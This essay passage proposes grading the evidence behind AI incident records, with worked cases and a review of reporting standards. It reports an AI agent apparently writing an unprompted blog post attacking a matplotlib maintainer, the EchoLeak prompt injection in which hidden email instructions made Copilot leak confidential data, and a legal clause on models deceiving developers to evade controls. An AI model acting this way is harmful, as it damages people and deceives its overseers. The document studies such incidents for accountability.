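The editor grades each of the first four claims on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, and stops if one is unlikely. For example, if an AI system was probably switched off during a crash, the editor does not grade how much it contributed.

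Each grade has a short note on the source, covering its access to this particular fact, what it gains if people believe the claim, and whose evidence the claim ultimately rests on. The note explains the grade but does not change it. The editor has already taken the source's position into account, so readers should not mark the claim down again, as they might with a D2 in the Admiralty Code.

Severity has its own field, which describes the harm if the claims are true. No formula combines it with the grades.

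Every grade carries a date and a reason, and the old grades stay on the page. Atherton and McGregor already ask editors to distinguish what people knew at each stage, as a guard against hindsight. The editor also sets a date for the next check whenever an investigation or lawsuit is open. For the claim that AI was involved in the Tesla crash at Spring, the history would be:

- **April 2021: Uncertain.** A constable inferred an empty driver's seat from the position of the bodies. Tesla denied that Autopilot was on. Check again when federal investigators report.
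- **May 2021: Unlikely.** The owner's camera showed him getting into the driver's seat, and Autosteer was not available on the street.
- **February 2023: Unlikely.** The final report blamed an impaired driver. Inquiry closed.

This record would have dropped out of the totals within about a month, but anyone who remembered the headline could still have found it. If a claim's only source is withdrawn and nothing contradicts the claim, it moves to "cannot be judged", with a note of the withdrawal.

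Deployment trackers also need a way to show that somebody searched and found nothing. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of laws and policies, is a good model. It records "confirmed absences" alongside the provisions it found, so readers can tell which gaps were checked.

To measure agreement, a second editor grades a random sample without seeing the first editor's grades. The Agent Incident Registry lacked this safeguard. A sample of 100 would be enough to start. If the two editors agree on 80, the true agreement rate is probably within eight percentage points of 80%. The tracker should publish the raw agreement rate and kappa for each claim, because editors will probably agree more often on whether an event happened than on whether AI contributed to it.

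Finally, the tracker publishes several totals. A strict count includes records whose first three claims are all established, a middle count includes those whose first three are all probable or better, and a broad count includes every event with no claim in the chain graded unlikely. Even the middle count includes some weak records, because three claims that each have a 75% chance of being true, given the ones before, are all true only 42% of the time.

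The same registry shows how a range can reveal uncertainty. Kumar and colleagues flagged 113 records in which it was debatable who or what had acted. Of the records in which they judged that the agent had acted, 33% involved real harm, or 32% without the flagged records. But when they reassigned the flagged records to make this share as low or as high as possible, it ranged from 27% to 42%.

They also tested how much the results depended on a few websites. Removing the ten websites that had supplied the most records raised the share of real harm in their main group from 24% to 40%, while removing medium-confidence records changed it by two points. A tracker should therefore also publish totals that exclude its largest sources.

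### Four cases under the scheme

The table applies the scheme to three contested cases and to the Observatory's highest-scored incident, the coding agent's blog post against a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a software library with about 130 million downloads a month.

| | Tesla crash at Spring | Kargu-2 in Libya | PromptLock | Matplotlib agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event happened | Established | Probable: drones attacked retreating troops | Unlikely: criminals attacked someone with it | Established |
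| AI was involved | Unlikely | Cannot be judged | Not graded | Probable |
| AI contributed to the harm | Not graded | Cannot be judged | Not graded | Established |
| The record names the right system | Not graded | Uncertain | Not graded | No model named |
| Number affected | Established: two deaths | Cannot be judged | No known victims | Established: one person |
| Added claim | The driver's seat was empty: Unlikely | Kargu-2s were in Libya: Probable | The program exists: Established | Nobody told the agent to attack: Uncertain |
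| Position of the main source | Federal investigators examined the car and had no stake in the answer | UN experts traced shipments but showed no knowledge of the drones' settings | ESET had the files and sells protection against malware | The agent's owner ran it and could be blamed for its conduct |
| Severity if true | Two deaths | Armed attack, casualties unknown | Extortion and loss of files | Damage to one person's reputation |

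An ungraded total could include all four stories as AI incidents. The strict count includes none of them, the middle count includes only the matplotlib agent, and the broad count adds the Kargu-2. PromptLock would be recorded as a hazard instead of an incident, because the program is real but no criminal is known to have used it.

The single score of 8 that Shaffer Shane and colleagues reported for the matplotlib case doesn't show how much the support varies between claims. The post certainly exists. The owner's admission that an agent wrote it is believable because it was embarrassing. The claim that the agent made the attack unprompted is weaker because, although anyone can read the instructions the owner released, outsiders can't confirm that the agent received no others.

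Editors could reasonably dispute some of these grades. One might call the claim about the agent's instructions probable, because the researchers investigated further and found no sign of malicious prompting. If each grade came with a written reason, the disagreement would be about a specific piece of evidence.

### What existing proposals ask for

The most developed standard for reporting AI incidents comes from the OECD. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, compared four existing resources, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's own monitor. They found 88 possible fields and kept 29, of which 7 are mandatory:

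- the title and a description
- how the AI system is related to the incident
- who is submitting the report, and their connection to the event
- supporting material
- severity and type of harm

None of the 29 fields records how strong the evidence is. Ten fields qualified by appearing in at least three of the four resources, which made this omission likely. The OECD added the other 19 because it considered them essential, and strength of evidence could have been one of them.

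Two of the mandatory fields come close to what a grader needs. In one, submitters choose whether the AI system was a direct cause, a contributing factor or something else, but they can't say how sure they are. In the other, they state whether they work for the developer, use the system or suffered the harm, which reveals their interest. But a single option covers people with "first-hand knowledge, research etc.", so a grader can't tell a witness from someone who has read about the case. A confidence field beside the causal question and a separate option for witnesses would fix most of these problems.

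Agarwal and Nene's *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* proposes hiding the names and email addresses of people who submit incidents. It also proposes hiding the field that lists the news sources they used, though a public link to an article would remain. A tracker could protect submitters and still publish their relation to the event and the origin of each claim.

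Other proposals would improve the evidence itself. In March 2024, researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) recommended combining compulsory reports from companies, voluntary reports and reports from the public. CSET's *Explainer for “An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting”* argues that each channel is inadequate alone, and cites health care, where voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. For a grading scheme, the most valuable part of the proposal is an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents, because an investigator with access to the system could settle whether AI contributed to a harm, which news reports rarely can.

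Ezell and colleagues want incident reports about AI agents to include the exact model and system version, the tools the agent used, and any parts of the activity log that don't expose private information. Developers would keep the full logs, including the agent's written reasoning, and release them to investigators on request.

One example is EchoLeak, a flaw that let a malicious email make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. The public advisories describe what could happen but not why the assistant followed the email's hidden instructions. An editor could therefore grade the flaw as established and its cause as uncertain.

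Logs also expire. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic normally kept users' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days, or for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. An investigator who learns of an incident from a newspaper months later may find that the best evidence has been deleted.

### What compulsory reports would add

Compulsory reports don't depend on journalists' interest in a story. A US crash filing for a self-driving car is good evidence that an automated system was involved, but much weaker evidence about whether the system contributed to the crash. In the Katy crash, for example, the driver had overridden the system.

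The European Union's AI Act requires reports on a wider range of incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) explains that a "serious incident" is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights. Reports are due within two days for infrastructure disruption, ten for a death and fifteen for the rest.

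Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must also report serious incidents, but the Act requires this only "without undue delay". Companies that signed its code of practice have accepted fixed deadlines. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), they must supply the chain of events, the model involved and an analysis of the root cause, and keep the documentation for five years. Public trackers lack this information.

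An early filing would still need regrading. Federal investigators took 26 days to publish preliminary findings on the Katy crash and almost two years to publish the final report on the Spring crash. A company that must report a death within ten days will often not know the cause, and it has an interest in which cause it names. The filings go to authorities, so trackers benefit only if the authorities publish them.

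Compulsory reports also wouldn't cover everything that trackers now collect. California's law requires developers of the most advanced models to report, among other things, a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. Most of the deception in the Observatory's collection targeted users, so this clause probably wouldn't cover it. Companies also can't report incidents they don't notice, and Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

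Most countries are further behind. Of the 105 entries on serious-incident reporting in the survey of middle powers, only 27 record a duty or recommendation to report. Australia and the United Kingdom each have more than 40 provisions on AI governance in the survey, but only two on serious-incident reporting.

### Objections to grading

The obvious objection to grading is the time it would take, since volunteers and a small staff maintain the AI Incident Database. If an editor who has just read the sources needs 20 minutes to grade a record, the 148 records added between May and July 2026 would have taken about 49 hours, and double-grading one in five would have added another 10, which is manageable. The old records would take much longer, because an editor would have to reread about four reports for each one. The database held 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports in March 2026, according to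 *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*. At an hour per incident, grading them would occupy one person for most of a year.

A tracker could start with new records and grade older ones when a researcher wants to count them. Language models could draft the grades if people check a sample without seeing the drafts. The work of regrading is harder to reduce. It continues as long as the database exists, and judging by the trackers' existing records, it is the task they are most likely to neglect. Limiting scheduled checks to records with an open investigation or lawsuit would reduce the work but would miss unexpected corrections.

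A second worry is false precision. Army captains took the same Admiralty grade to mean a probability anywhere from 40% to 80%, and five labels could hide similar disagreement. Printing the ranges helps readers but doesn't help editors choose between them more accurately. Trackers can test the ranges by checking what share of the "probable" claims that officials later investigated turned out to be true. If the share is 60%, the label needs a new range or a stricter test. If two editors seldom agree on how to grade a claim, the tracker should merge some of the grades for it.

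This test has a gap that no tracker can close by itself. Officials investigate fatal crashes far more often than bad dietary advice, so a range that holds for crashes may not hold for chatbots. Many claims about causes will never be resolved, and for those claims editors should use "uncertain" and "cannot be judged" freely, even if those two labels fill most of the contribution column.

Grades could also create legal trouble. A plaintiff's lawyer could quote an "established" grade against a company, and a company's lawyer could quote an "unlikely" grade against someone who was harmed. A company might also sue the tracker over a grade it considers false. Publishing the reason and date for each grade, and giving the people concerned a chance to reply, would make it easier to defend as a judgement of the public evidence on that date. Ungraded records carry risks too. The title of the Spring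 record, for example, makes an unsupported statement about cruise control. But a small organisation would need legal advice before grading claims about named companies.

The risk to companies is harder to remove. In his slides for a workshop at America's standards institute, McGregor pointed out that data that companies need to make products safer can also serve as evidence in product liability cases. A company that expects a public grade may disclose less. McGregor also noted that governments deploy a great deal of AI, so they have their own reasons to collect records of its failures. They could begin with their own systems, without waiting for companies to volunteer data.

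The most serious objection is that grades could penalise victims whom the press ignores. Agarwal and Nene found that the United States, the United Kingdom and China accounted for about 60% of the incidents in the AIAAIC Repository, and that American and European outlets supplied the most reports to the AI Incident Database. Someone harmed by a welfare algorithm in a country with few reporters may have no evidence but their own account, while the agency keeps the records. A tracker that graded evidence by the number of articles would give that person's case a low grade.

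The scheme avoids some of this because the grade does not decide whether a record gets in, and a first-hand account counts as direct access even if no newspaper printed it. If an agency or company holds the decisive evidence and won't release it, the source note should record that, so readers don't blame the victim for the gap. Airwars made a similar allowance for local reporting when it relaxed its two-source rule in Gaza.

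The strict count would still be biased, because regulators, courts and accident investigators usually establish claims about contribution, and some countries lack these bodies. A map of strictly counted incidents would therefore partly show where investigators work, and a country without them could look safe. Researchers comparing countries should use the broad count, and trackers should publish the share of each country's claims that editors could not judge.
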